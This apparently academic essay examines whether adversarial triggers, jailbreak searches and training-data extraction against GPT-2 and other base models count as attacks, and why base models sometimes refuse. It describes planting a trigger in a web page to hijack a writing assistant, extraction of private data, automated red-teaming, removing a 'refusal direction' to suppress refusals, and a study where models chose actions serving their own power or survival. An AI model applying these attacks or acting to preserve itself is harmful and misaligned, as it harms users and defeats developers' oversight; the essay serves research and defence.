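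The phrase "never supposed to" doesn't specify who sets the restriction, so whether GPT-2 meets the condition in that definition depends on how we read it. If the condition is about training, GPT-2 does not meet it. If it is about what the developer promised, the answer depends on what OpenAI published with the model. The condition does hold if an operator adopts it as a rule for a product, or if researchers stipulate it in order to measure something. Carlini and colleagues mostly stipulate it, saying that they are largely unconcerned with any practical adversary and want to measure worst-case behaviour. On that reading, the 84% measures how far a search can steer GPT-2, rather than how often anyone's restriction failed.

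The NIST catalogue contains a similar mismatch. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs. They treat it as a form of "misuse enablement", in which an attacker gets around technical restrictions that the system's owner has imposed, such as safety training and system prompts (an operator's standing instructions, placed ahead of the user's text). They then list "universal adversarial triggers", the term from 2019, among the techniques for prompting attacks, and describe them as strings that produce the "desired affirmative response" whatever the rest of the input. An affirmative response is worth seeking only from a model that might refuse, so the description fits the strings that Zou and colleagues used against refusal-trained models in 2023. It does not fit the GPT-2 trigger, which had no owner's restriction to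 get around.

### Someone's security requirement

Gilmer and colleagues ask what a real attacker would want from a system and how the attacker could get it. Many papers on adversarial images were motivated by the danger that altered stop signs might make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker with this aim could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs already get knocked over, so a car's designers have to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if an attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal without causing a labelling error, research on such errors may be missing something important about the system's security.

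They also sort attackers by how freely they can choose the input. At one extreme, the attacker must make a change that no human can detect, and at the other, any input will do. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need undetectable changes and could not find a compelling one. Their realistic cases have looser constraints. In one, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter, and the viewers put up with a cropped picture. In another, a "content troll" wants to get any objectionable content onto a social media service. The troll's post is a breach because the service has a rule against it, whereas keeping the same picture on the troll's own computer would break no rule.

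The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues defines an "integrity violation" roughly as an attacker forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker. The objectives are those of the whole system, so an email program could misperform even if the language model inside it predicts text perfectly. Article 15 of the AI Act also covers more than mistakes, because it requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Neither text settles the 2019 case, because the NIST catalogue is voluntary guidance and a downloaded copy of GPT-2 is not in itself a high-risk system.

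One can object that this criterion is too easy to satisfy, since somebody will dislike almost any output and every rude prompt might then count as an attack. A reasonable safeguard, from Gilmer and colleagues, is to require anyone who claims a security problem to describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and options, and to give at least one convincing example of a system where they apply. We can then ask whose requirement the input violates, and whether that person had any reason to expect the system to meet it.

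### What OpenAI promised

A developer's promises could give people such a reason. OpenAI released GPT-2 with a model card, a short document on a model's intended uses and known limits. When it released the largest version, OpenAI said the card was meant to give people "a sense of the issues inherent to language models". It named AI researchers as the primary intended users, in a passage that Hugging Face reproduces.

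In the model card, OpenAI did not support uses that require the generated text to be true, because models like GPT-2 do not distinguish fact from fiction. It also did not recommend putting them into systems that interact with people unless the deployers first studied the biases relevant to their use. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two largest versions on probes of gender, racial and religious bias, so it advised equal caution with every size. The notes that accompany the code add that the models are likely to be biased because their training data contained many biased texts.

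Hugging Face gives an example from the smallest version. It ran the opening "The White man worked as a" five times, and the samples included a bus conductor, a plumber and a journalist. With "Black" in place of "White", the five samples included a car salesman and a police sergeant, but also a slave and a "man-eating monster". Ten samples are too few to measure a rate, but they show that an everyday prompt can bring out the problem.

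OpenAI breaks no promise when GPT-2 writes something racist, so on this reading too, GPT-2 does not meet the condition that it was "never supposed to generate" toxic text. But given the warnings, the security requirement passes to whoever deploys the model. A company that builds a chat program on GPT-2 becomes responsible for the bias study that OpenAI recommended, and its customers can reasonably expect the program not to abuse them. That study would probably not find a trigger, because it would use the kinds of prompt that customers type. The 2019 experiment gave deployers some evidence about this kind of worst case.

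### Two threat models

A threat model describes who attacks a system, with what access and for what purpose. Carlini and colleagues describe two that are common for language models. In the first, a malicious user tries to get the model to produce outputs that go against the developer's principles, and doesn't need to hide the attempt. In the second, a malicious third party attacks an honest user by planting text in something the model will read for that user, such as an email. Vassilev and colleagues make the same division and note that the victim in the second is often the user.

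Suppose someone downloads GPT-2, runs it at home and types in the 2019 trigger to get racist text. The malicious-user threat model assumes that the developer has used some alignment technique to make the model follow certain principles, and OpenAI had not done this with GPT-2. The output doesn't violate the user's requirements, because they wanted racist text, and no operator is involved. If they post the text online, it harms the people it insults, but that harm comes from the posting and does not depend on the trigger.

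The trigger also adds very little to what this person could already do. Wallace and colleagues needed thirty racist sentences as targets to find it, so anyone who repeats their search already has thirty racist sentences to use as prompts. Neither 2019 study measured how GPT-2 continues those sentences, but at least 8% of samples were toxic after the toxic half-sentences of Gehman and colleagues, which gives some idea. At that rate, a person needs 12 or 13 samples on average to get one toxic text, compared with fewer than two at the trigger's 63%. By this rough comparison, the trigger saves them only about eleven samples from a small model on their own computer. They could also skip prompting and train their copy further on toxic text, which is also easier than searching for a trigger.

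If somebody else hosts the model, an operator is also involved. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues invited readers to try their own inputs in an online demo of GPT-2. If the host of such a service forbids abusive text, a user breaks that rule by typing either the trigger or an ordinary racist sentence.

Suppose a company uses GPT-2 in a writing assistant, which reads the web pages a customer has open and suggests how to continue her text. An outsider hides the trigger in a page, and when the customer opens it, the suggestions turn racist. The customer gets abuse instead of help, the company has delivered it under its own name, and an outsider has controlled output he had no right to control. This case fits NIST's definition of an integrity violation well. OpenAI's choice of training objective doesn't matter here, because the violated requirement comes from the company and its customer.

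The outsider could have hidden an ordinary racist paragraph in the page instead, and GPT-2 would probably have produced more racist text. That would be just as much an attack. The trigger is more practical because it is short and someone who glances at the page may mistake it for a formatting error, while a paragraph of abuse would stand out. But the published triggers are easier to detect than they could be, because they contain group names and swearwords that a simple word filter might catch.

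The outsider would benefit most from a single string that works whatever the customer has written, since the outsider cannot know that text in advance. Wallace and colleagues designed their method for this situation. Their loss averages over user inputs that come after the trigger, which makes sense only if somebody other than the user put the trigger there. Their examples of possible targets include translation systems and autocomplete keyboards, and they mention that a translation error once led to an arrest. They end by asking who is responsible when a model produces "egregious outputs given seemingly benign inputs". They motivated the experiment with an outsider who attacks a user, but they labelled only samples generated from the trigger alone, so their results are closer to what a person would get by prompting their own copy of the model.

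### Extracting training data

We can test the rule "no safety training, no attack" on another experiment with GPT-2. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered passages of the model's training text just by querying it. They generated many samples from the largest version in three ways, then ranked them by six measures to find text to which GPT-2 assigned a suspiciously high probability compared with a separate model. They took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations and, with OpenAI's help, checked all 1,800 against the training data. More than 600 were word-for-word copies, including 67% of the candidates from the best combination. One copy contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

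Carlini and colleagues call this an attack, although OpenAI had never trained GPT-2 to keep secrets. They also observe that the model's training objective rewards memorisation, since the loss is lowest when the model has memorised which token follows every prefix in the training set. If a prefix occurs only once, the best prediction gives the next token a probability of 1, which adds −log 1 = 0 to the loss.

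The argument about GPT-2 therefore applies here too. OpenAI trained the model to match web text, web text contains phone numbers, and a prompt can select a passage with a phone number in it, so a model that continues with the number is behaving as it was trained to. If this reasoning showed that the toxicity trigger was no attack, it would also show that extracting private email from a model trained on it was no attack. Carlini and colleagues mention a product of roughly that kind, Gmail's autocomplete, which Google trained on users' private messages. A stranger who extracts one of those messages has breached the writer's privacy, whatever the developer trained the model to do. So the rule is false, and so is the premise that an attack must make the model itself fail.

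The phone number that GPT-2 gives after that person's name is the right one, so a predictor with perfect knowledge of the web would give it too. A defender of the rule could still call memorising an error, on the grounds that the model had fitted its sample of the web too closely. But on average it had not, and GPT-2's loss on its training text was only about 10% lower than on new text. Carlini and colleagues were looking for exceptions to the average, passages that GPT-2 had memorised even though they appeared in very few documents, and they speak of memorisation that we might consider "unintended". The loss, however, does not measure what anyone intended.

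Eliciting toxic text is only partly analogous to extracting training data. Extraction gives a person information they did not have before, while searching for a toxicity trigger gives them more of what they fed into the search. Someone whose private message is in the training data already has an interest in keeping it secret, so a user can violate that interest alone at home. Racist text does harm when it reaches people or when someone uses it against them. Extraction is therefore a counterexample to the general rule, but it does not show that every use of a toxicity trigger is an attack.

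For GPT-2, the two cases are closer. Carlini and colleagues chose this model partly because its training text came from the public web, which limited the harm of the experiment, and they could find the extracted passages with a web search. NIST defines a privacy compromise as unauthorised access to "restricted or proprietary information", and most of the extracted text was neither. The researchers instead appeal to contextual integrity, the theory that privacy suffers when information leaves the setting for which somebody shared it. The person with the fax number had posted those details as contacts for a software project, and a chatbot might repeat them to a stranger who had asked about something else. Such a leak can happen without an adversary. The researchers found a memorised passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI itself had published.

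One could extend this reasoning to toxic text, since a rant that forum members chose to read might reach a writing assistant's customer who did not choose to read it. This complaint, too, depends on a product that carries the text from one setting to the other, so a person alone with a downloaded model could not make it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, later extracted data from models with and without safety training. Existing methods were enough for the models without it. For ChatGPT they had to develop a new method, which made the model abandon its chatbot style and emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. They call both procedures attacks, although only the one against ChatGPT had to overcome behaviour that OpenAI had trained into the model. The people whose data was extracted had the same grievance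 in both cases.

### Four cases compared

A trigger that fools the film-review classifier in the table breaches a requirement only where somebody relies on the labels, and nobody does in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues give an example where labels matter, in which a sentence added to a fake news article makes a classifier accept it as legitimate. The jailbreak in the last row targets a hosted chatbot whose operator has rules about what the model may write.

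| Case | Does the model err? | Does it do what its developer trained it to avoid? | Does the input breach someone's security requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that flips film reviews | Yes, because the review is still positive | No | Only where somebody relies on the labels, as with a filter |
| Toxicity trigger for GPT-2 | No standard applies to the trigger alone; if a user's text follows, the output may be wrong for the product | No | No, if people prompt their own copy and keep the text; yes, if an outsider plants the trigger in a product |
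| Extraction of GPT-2's training data | No, because memorising lowers the training loss | No | Yes for private data; for public data, only on the contextual-integrity view |
| Jailbreak of a refusal-trained chatbot | Not necessarily, because the answer may be accurate | Yes | Yes, the operator's, and possibly that of people whom the answer helps someone to harm |

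## Do nonsense triggers find text the model learned?

There is good evidence that prompts written by people select which part of the learned text GPT-2 continues. The 2019 trigger is harder to explain this way, because no passage in the training corpus shows how such a string continues.

### What training leaves open

Two models could give identical probabilities after every passage of web text, yet respond to the trigger differently, one with racist abuse and the other with a recipe. Their losses would be equal, so training would give no reason to prefer either. GPT-2's response to the trigger depends on how parameters that training fitted to other contexts happen to apply to this one. Researchers normally check this kind of generalisation against fresh text of the same kind, but there is none for the trigger.

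Gibberish prompts found by search lie far outside the training corpus. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for ten-token prompts on Pythia, a family of base models with a public training corpus. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in these prompts never occur in that corpus.

In the mixture model of prompts, a model treats a prompt as evidence of what kind of text will follow. If it misjudges how strongly a common string points to toxic text, its loss rises and training corrects the mistake. Training does not correct such mistakes about nonsense strings. The search looks for the string that makes racist text most probable, so it will favour strings that the model wrongly treats as evidence of racist text as well as strings that are real evidence of it.

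A toy calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that nonsense strings carry no information about the document, and that the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one bit, a factor of two in the odds. Only about one string in 13 billion would then shift the odds by at least 6.4 bits, the gap between the original trigger and the bare ethnic noun. But there are about 10^28 possible triggers, so about 10^18 of them would shift the odds that much. The real search examines a tiny fraction of these, though it uses gradients to find promising ones. The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve even this far from the average, which is a guess.

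Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue in *BayesPrompt* that the search produces gibberish because it maximises P(a | q), the probability of the answer a given the prompt q, and ignores P(q), the probability that anyone would write the prompt. Finding the prompt that probably came before an answer requires both, because P(q | a) is proportional to P(a | q) × P(q). They fine-tuned a small Llama model to answer questions and searched for ten-token prompts that would lead to 371 known answers. The ordinary search often found gibberish that made the answer more probable than the real question did. When they included P(q) and sampled prompts instead of maximising, they got readable questions that made the answer slightly less probable than the real ones did. One would expect a search that selects for overestimates to find strings that predict the answer better than the real question, although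 such strings may also just contain a strong hint.

### The same search on friendly and abusive corpora

If a trigger only finds learned text, then what it finds should depend on the model's training data. *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (He and Glass, 2018) ran the same search on three groups of models that reply to a single line of dialogue. One group was trained on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and another on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations on set topics. The speakers in both corpora are friendly. The third group was trained on film subtitles, which contain many insults and threats.

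He and Glass wrote 200 hostile sentences, such as "shut up" and "i order you", and extended the list to 1,000 with small additions such as "oh" and "well". For each sentence, they searched for an input that would make the model produce it. In the strictest test, the sentence had to be the model's reply when it always chose the most probable next word. In the looser tests, the sentence's words only had to be about as probable as those in real replies from the test data, either individually or on average over the sentence. They ran the looser tests allowing any input, and again allowing only inputs that a language model rated about as likely as ordinary sentences.

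The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 hostile sentences that the search elicited. It covers the easier to steer of the two designs tested.

| Test | Ubuntu support | Switchboard calls | Film subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reply, any input | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Every word probable, any input | 16.7 | 0.1 | 29.4 |
| Every word probable, ordinary input | 10.2 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Average word probable, any input | 57.7 | 20.8 | 73.5 |
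| Average word probable, ordinary input | 49.2 | 19.6 | 60.8 |

If triggers could lead only to learned text, the two friendly columns should be close to zero. If the search could force any output, the three columns should be about equal, and the models should also produce strings of random common words. He and Glass tried 500 such strings per corpus and never elicited one under any test, so the search cannot force every output. The results of the strictest test fit the premise well, with no hostile sentences from the friendly corpora and 66 from the subtitles.

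The looser tests fit it less well. When the search used ordinary inputs and required every word to be probable, it did as well on the Ubuntu model as on the subtitles model. He and Glass set the probability threshold from each model's own average on its test data, so it was slightly lower for Ubuntu (about 2.0% per word, against 2.5% for the subtitles), but that difference is too small to explain the result. Friendliness doesn't fully explain it either, since Switchboard is just as friendly and yielded almost nothing. He and Glass think the Ubuntu model's replies depend more on the input, which makes it easier to steer. Switchboard also has only 1.2 million words of training text, against 16 million for Ubuntu and 36 million for the subtitles.

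More than 70% of the sentences behind the Ubuntu result never appear in the training chats, even as part of a longer sentence. One of them is "i will kill you". He and Glass traced it to the people in these chats, who constantly write about killing processes (stopping programs) and make jokes such as "your mom might kill you if you wipe out her win7". The model combined the words into a threat that it could give in reply to a remark about stopping a program. The chats were friendly, and the most likely explanation for the hostile sentence is that the model generalised too far, because training had shown it what people say but no examples of what they would avoid saying.

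The Ubuntu hits are much weaker than the GPT-2 result, however. "i will kill you" is five tokens long, counting the end-of-sentence marker, and if each token has a probability of only 2%, the model gives the whole reply about once in several hundred million samples. Any particular harmless reply of that length may be just as rare. The GPT-2 trigger made racist text the usual outcome, but the search never made a hostile sentence the Ubuntu model's most probable reply.

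He and Glass also built a model small enough to test on every possible input. It read one word and spelled out the next, and they fed it every combination of six characters. It never produced any of 500 hostile phrases. About 20% of one version's outputs and 51% of the other's were outside its vocabulary, and these looked like slightly misspelled English words, such as "businesse" and "communistr". Some of these misspellings may come from deliberate ones in the training data. Still, the result suggests that when an input falls outside the training text, the output can resemble what the model learned without being something it learned.

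### Pretraining with and without toxic text

These three corpora differ in size and subject as well as tone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, changed only the amount of toxic text. They trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same quantity of filtered, almost non-toxic web text, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussion. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%.

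The added posts made the models respond more toxically to ordinary prompts. On a sample of 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues' set of half-sentences, the toxicity score was 31 out of 100 for the model without 4chan posts and 46 for the model with 10% 4chan posts. Li and colleagues then attacked both models with the search that Zou and colleagues had developed against refusal-trained models. It succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts for the first model and 82% for the second, a difference of four prompts that chance could easily produce.

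A model with almost no toxic text in its training was as easy to break as one with plenty, but this may not count against the premise, because the 200 prompts were harmful requests and success meant a harmful completion. Abusive forum posts are not an obvious source of such completions, and ordinary web text may have taught both models enough to produce them. Li and colleagues also don't report how often the prompts alone produced harmful completions. Neither model had been through refusal training, so some of the requests might have led to harmful completions without any optimised string. Testing the premise would require searching for strings that elicit toxic text from both models, with the rate after plain prompts as a control.

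### When a search can reach almost anything

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) measured how often a strong search can make a model produce a chosen text. They used chat versions of LLaMA 2 and the chat model Vicuna, all trained to follow human preferences. For each of 800 target texts, they searched for 20 gibberish tokens that would make the model reproduce the target word for word when it always took the most probable token. The table gives the percentage of successes, with 200 targets in each column.

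| Model | Toxic strings | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Corporate emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81 | 66 | 40 | 35 |
| Vicuna-13B | 77 | 71 | 44 | 35 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 55 | 40 | 29 | 20 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 42 | 30 | 13 | 13 |

All four models reproduced toxic strings more often than Wikipedia sentences. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety training does not cover such unusual inputs. The results for other targets matter more to the premise that triggers find text the model learned. LLaMA2-7B, for example, reproduced "Thanks for letting me know about the change in this deal." The model did not need to have read that sentence to write it, since any fluent writer of office English could.

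A successful search is evidence that the model had learned a text only to the extent that searches succeed more often on learned text than on other text. In the experiment with 4chan posts, the two success rates were 82% and 80%, a ratio of 1.03, so a success there is almost no evidence about what the model had read. He and Glass's strictest test is much more informative. It succeeded on 6.6% of the subtitles and on none of the 1,000 sentences from the friendly corpora. The true rate for the friendly corpora could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the ratio is at least 22. If the 1,000 sentences count as only 200 independent ones, because the rest are variants, the minimum is about 4.

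So the trigger adds little evidence that GPT-2 had learned abuse. The main evidence is the toxic documents in its training corpus and how its output changed when researchers trained copies of it on cleaner or more toxic text.

Cherepanova and Zou's search succeeded on fewer than 3% of targets that were strings of random tokens. It also succeeded less often on long targets. On Vicuna-7B, the rate was 91% for texts of up to ten tokens and under 20% for those longer than 22. They also tested a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search elicited 36% of 60 facts from the books, down from 66% for the original model. What a model has learned clearly affects how hard a text is to elicit, but these success rates don't sharply separate texts the model has learned from texts it hasn't.

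### What the gibberish contains

Some gibberish prompts do work the way the premise describes. When Cherepanova and Zou searched for prompts that would produce Wikipedia sentences, the results often contained "Wikipedia" or "wiki", although none of the target sentences contained those words. Prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". We would expect this on the mixture view, because a token that identifies the kind of document raises the odds of everything such documents contain.

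Rakotonirina and colleagues found more structure in the prompts they made for Pythia. They could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the output, and many of the remaining tokens could be swapped for unrelated ones. The last token mattered most, along with a few keywords. The joins between prompts and continuations also looked like natural text, unlike the joins inside the prompts. One prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among stray punctuation and ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues." In cases like this we can see why the model continued as it did. But Rakotonirina and colleagues chose targets that the model had already written after ordinary prompts, so their experiment doesn't show whether gibberish elicits text that ordinary prompts do not.

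Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can understand gibberish. They took 100 easy arithmetic word problems and searched for a garbled version of each that models could translate back into the original. They then gave a model the garbled text and asked the question in plain English. After eight worked examples in ordinary language, the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B answered 38% and 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% and 87% for the natural text. The result therefore does not depend on chat training. When Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time from the garbled text given to a chat model, the tokens that came from the original problem mattered most.

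But their search started from the shuffled words of the original, and the results were much worse when they excluded those words. The models seem to have picked out keywords and guessed how they fitted together, which is very different from finding meaning in arbitrary tokens. The 2019 trigger gives a model far less to work with than a shuffled arithmetic problem does.

Other findings support the view that gibberish exploits places where training only loosely constrained the model's behaviour. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used a method from *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) to search for gibberish prompts that lead to similar continuations to natural ones. In the two models whose training text they could inspect, the gibberish relied on rarer tokens than the natural prompts did. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the models were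 undertrained on these tokens, which would give the tokens an unusually strong effect during the search. Although the two kinds of prompt led to similar outputs, a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy from the models' internal activations.

The mixture view also predicts that if each token adds a little evidence, removing one should weaken a trigger's effect gradually. Cherepanova and Zou found instead that more than 70% of their prompts failed when they removed or replaced a single token. But they counted only word-for-word reproduction as success, and a small shift in the probabilities can be enough to prevent that.

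### Taking the GPT-2 trigger apart

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) tested the original trigger, apparently on OPT-350M, a Meta model on which it also works, and judged the output by hand. As they deleted words from the left, racist output became less frequent but disappeared only when the ethnic noun was all that remained. The mixture view predicts this gradual decline, although they drew only ten sentences for each shortened trigger.

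They also tried all 24 orderings of the trigger's four words, and only 6 gave coherent racist text. The trigger worked in 5 of the 6 orderings that end with the ethnic noun and in 1 of the other 18, so when the noun came last, the order of the remaining words hardly mattered. Changing the order also changes how the text splits into tokens, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with word order.

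The trigger still worked when Subhash and colleagues replaced the noun at its end with other ethnic or religious groups, and nationalities such as Americans or Russians also led to offensive text. When they tried 100 random English words in its place, only 5 led to problematic output, among them "dangerous" and "atheist". The noun alone had also rarely led GPT-2 to racist text. The simplest reading is that the other words make hostility more likely and the noun gives it a target. That fits the premise reasonably well, since hostile text about named groups is common on the web, but the test covers only one trigger and one small model.

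Subhash and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for such results. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors over the tokens of each text, then compared the trigger with ten groups of sentences. The trigger was closest to racist sentences, including some that the search had never used as targets, and further from positive sentences about the same ethnic groups. They suggest that the model processes the trigger much like racist text, even though it looks like gibberish to people.

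This is weaker support than it appears. GPT-2 computes its next-token probabilities from the final layer, so two texts that lead to similar continuations tend to have similar vectors there, whatever the reason. The method also reduces the vectors from 768 dimensions to fewer, which can distort distances, as Subhash and colleagues acknowledge. For triggers about vaccines and the flat Earth, the nearest sentences included some that argued the opposite, which suggests that closeness reflects subject more than opinion.

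### Toxic text close to ordinary text

Some of the toxic text that searches find can be explained without off-distribution generalisation. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to attack another using text to which the target assigned high probability. The attacker received a harmless Reddit conversation and added a passage, and the target continued the text. The attacker received a reward when the continuation was unsafe and a further reward when its own passage had low perplexity. The targets were pretrained models that Hardy and colleagues had not trained further.

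They scored the continuations with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe, which is a broader category than toxic. In a 2025 version of the paper, when each model faced an attacker built from the same model, the average score was 6.6% for TinyLlama, 22.7% for Llama-3.1 8B, 24.9% for Qwen 7B and 75.8% for Mistral 7B. Hardy and colleagues quote a range of 22% to 75.8%, which leaves out TinyLlama. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1 8B, the classifier rated 39% of continuations as probably unsafe when the attacker was trained and 2.6% when it was untrained. The trained attacker's passages were almost as natural as the untrained model's, with a perplexity of about 39 compared with 21.

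The rates depended much more on the attacker than on the target. Passages from the Mistral attacker averaged 66% to 76% on all four models, while passages from the TinyLlama attacker averaged 6% to 7%. This suggests that the rate depends mostly on the wording of the passage, and that different base models respond similarly to the same wording. In the example Hardy and colleagues print, the attacker's passage follows a harmless conversation and blames most recent terrorist attacks on an identity group, and the target continues that it is understandable for Americans to fear them.

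People write such passages online, and others reply in kind, so here the loss bears on how a good predictor should continue them. A rate of 75.8% may still be too high, because the search picks out passages after which the model may overestimate the chance of unsafe text. But Hardy and colleagues' prefixes are a kind of text the model has seen often, and anyone could check the model's continuations against what people write after similar passages, which nobody can do for the 2019 trigger.

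## Do base models really have no safety behaviour?

The argument about GPT-2 assumes that a model trained only to predict text has no tendency to refuse that an attack would need to overcome. Researchers commonly assumed this of all base models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, states that base models do not refuse harmful requests. Other experiments have found that some base models do refuse, and some developers now include safety material in the pretraining text.

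### Base models that refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, compared three base models with chat versions built from them. The base models were Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion), whose chat version is Vicuna. The researchers gave every model the same 100 harmful requests and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat versions 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, so the two newer base models must also have averaged just under half.

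A base model may respond to a bare request by adding more requests, so Kissane and colleagues formatted each request as a dialogue, with labels for the user and the assistant. Qwen worked with its chat version's format, but Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until they changed its format slightly. For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, because it might have taught the base model how to reply. Arditi and colleagues put nothing before the request when they examined base models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

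On the mixture view, the label "assistant" is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. Assistants in ordinary writing sometimes decline requests, and a commenter on the post remarks that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". The model's refusal is then a prediction about what a character would say, as is the racist speech in a GPT-2 sample.

A high refusal rate can also reflect inability rather than caution. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that refused every harmful request in Hausa and looked safe because it could barely write the language. Another model, acting as judge, rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and 74.4% of the Hausa replies to harmless requests were unhelpful. The 3% refusal rate on harmless requests is good evidence that inability doesn't fully explain Kissane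 and colleagues' result, since a merely incapable model would have refused many of those requests too.

### Do base and chat models refuse in the same way?

Kissane and colleagues then looked inside the models, using a method from Arditi and colleagues. As a model reads text, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. The researchers averaged the activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, using 32 pairs, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, r, is the "refusal direction". They computed one from each base model and one from each chat model, then made two kinds of change to the base model's activations x:

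to induce refusal: x′ = x + c·r

to suppress refusal: x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

Here c is a number that sets the strength of the push, and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The second change removes the part of the activation along the refusal direction.

Adding the direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. Directions from the chat models worked on the base models too. This is only moderate evidence of a shared mechanism, because a strong enough intervention can change almost any model's output. Removing the direction is a better test, since it shows whether the model's own refusals depend on it. In Qwen and Gemma, removing it almost eliminated refusals. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two base models already used.

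The results differed for LLaMA 1. Adding the base model's direction often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", a reply claiming not to understand or not to be able to help. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing harmful requests. In Vicuna, removal worked with Vicuna's own direction but not with the base model's, so chat training probably built a new mechanism there. LLaMA 1 also writes less well than the newer models, which could explain some of the difference.

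Arditi and colleagues found that in four models, the base version's activations lined up with the refusal direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, much as the chat version's did. They concluded that safety training repurposes a representation that already exists in the base model. Kissane and colleagues report that at least two base models use this representation to refuse.

### Where the refusals come from

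ChatGPT's stock refusals spread across the web after its release in November 2022, and later base models may have learned to imitate them. Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 to check this, because Meta had collected its web pages before that date. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model doesn't need ChatGPT text to refuse. That text may still have affected the style of newer models' refusals, which often read like a chatbot's, while LLaMA 1's were short and blunt. But nobody compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained on ChatGPT's replies, so its influence on Qwen and Gemma is still a conjecture.

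The other explanations are conjectures too. Google says it filtered "unwanted or unsafe utterances" out of Gemma 2's pretraining text, which could make refusals more likely by removing examples of compliance. Alibaba included synthetic text and instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen2, and may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Ordinary people may also write "sorry, I can't help with that" often enough online to account for much of the behaviour. A commenter tested Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public corpus that predates ChatGPT, and found that it refused 13% of harmful requests. With Vicuna's introduction placed before the requests, it refused all of them, though many of those refusals were incompetent. The comment gives no rate for harmless requests, so the 100% may mostly reflect the model's inability to answer.

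*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the more general idea that text about AI assistants shapes how a base model plays one. The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers prompted each base model as an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival at the expense of its developers or users. The table gives the percentage of times each model chose that action.

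| Pretraining text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The drop from 40% to 6% matters most because the added documents did not cover those questions, so the model can't have picked up the answers from them. Tice and colleagues measured choices between two written options, not refusals or toxic text. Still, their result makes it more plausible that assistant dialogues on the web affect how later base models respond to requests.

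### Safe answers from a few examples

A prompt alone can make a base model behave much more safely. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put the same 1,011 tokens before every request, including a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and three sample questions with carefully styled answers. In one sample, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. ChatGPT then graded the safety of the replies to 200 harmful or provocative requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

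The base version of Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 with the request in a plain template and 1.97 with ordinary examples. It scored 4.29 with the description of the assistant and the three styled examples, and 4.97 with eight examples. The chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse, scored 5.00. The larger Llama 2 70B rose from 1.50 to 4.88 with the description and a single example. That example was about renewable energy and contained no refusal, so the improvement must have come from the description, the polite style of the answer, or both.

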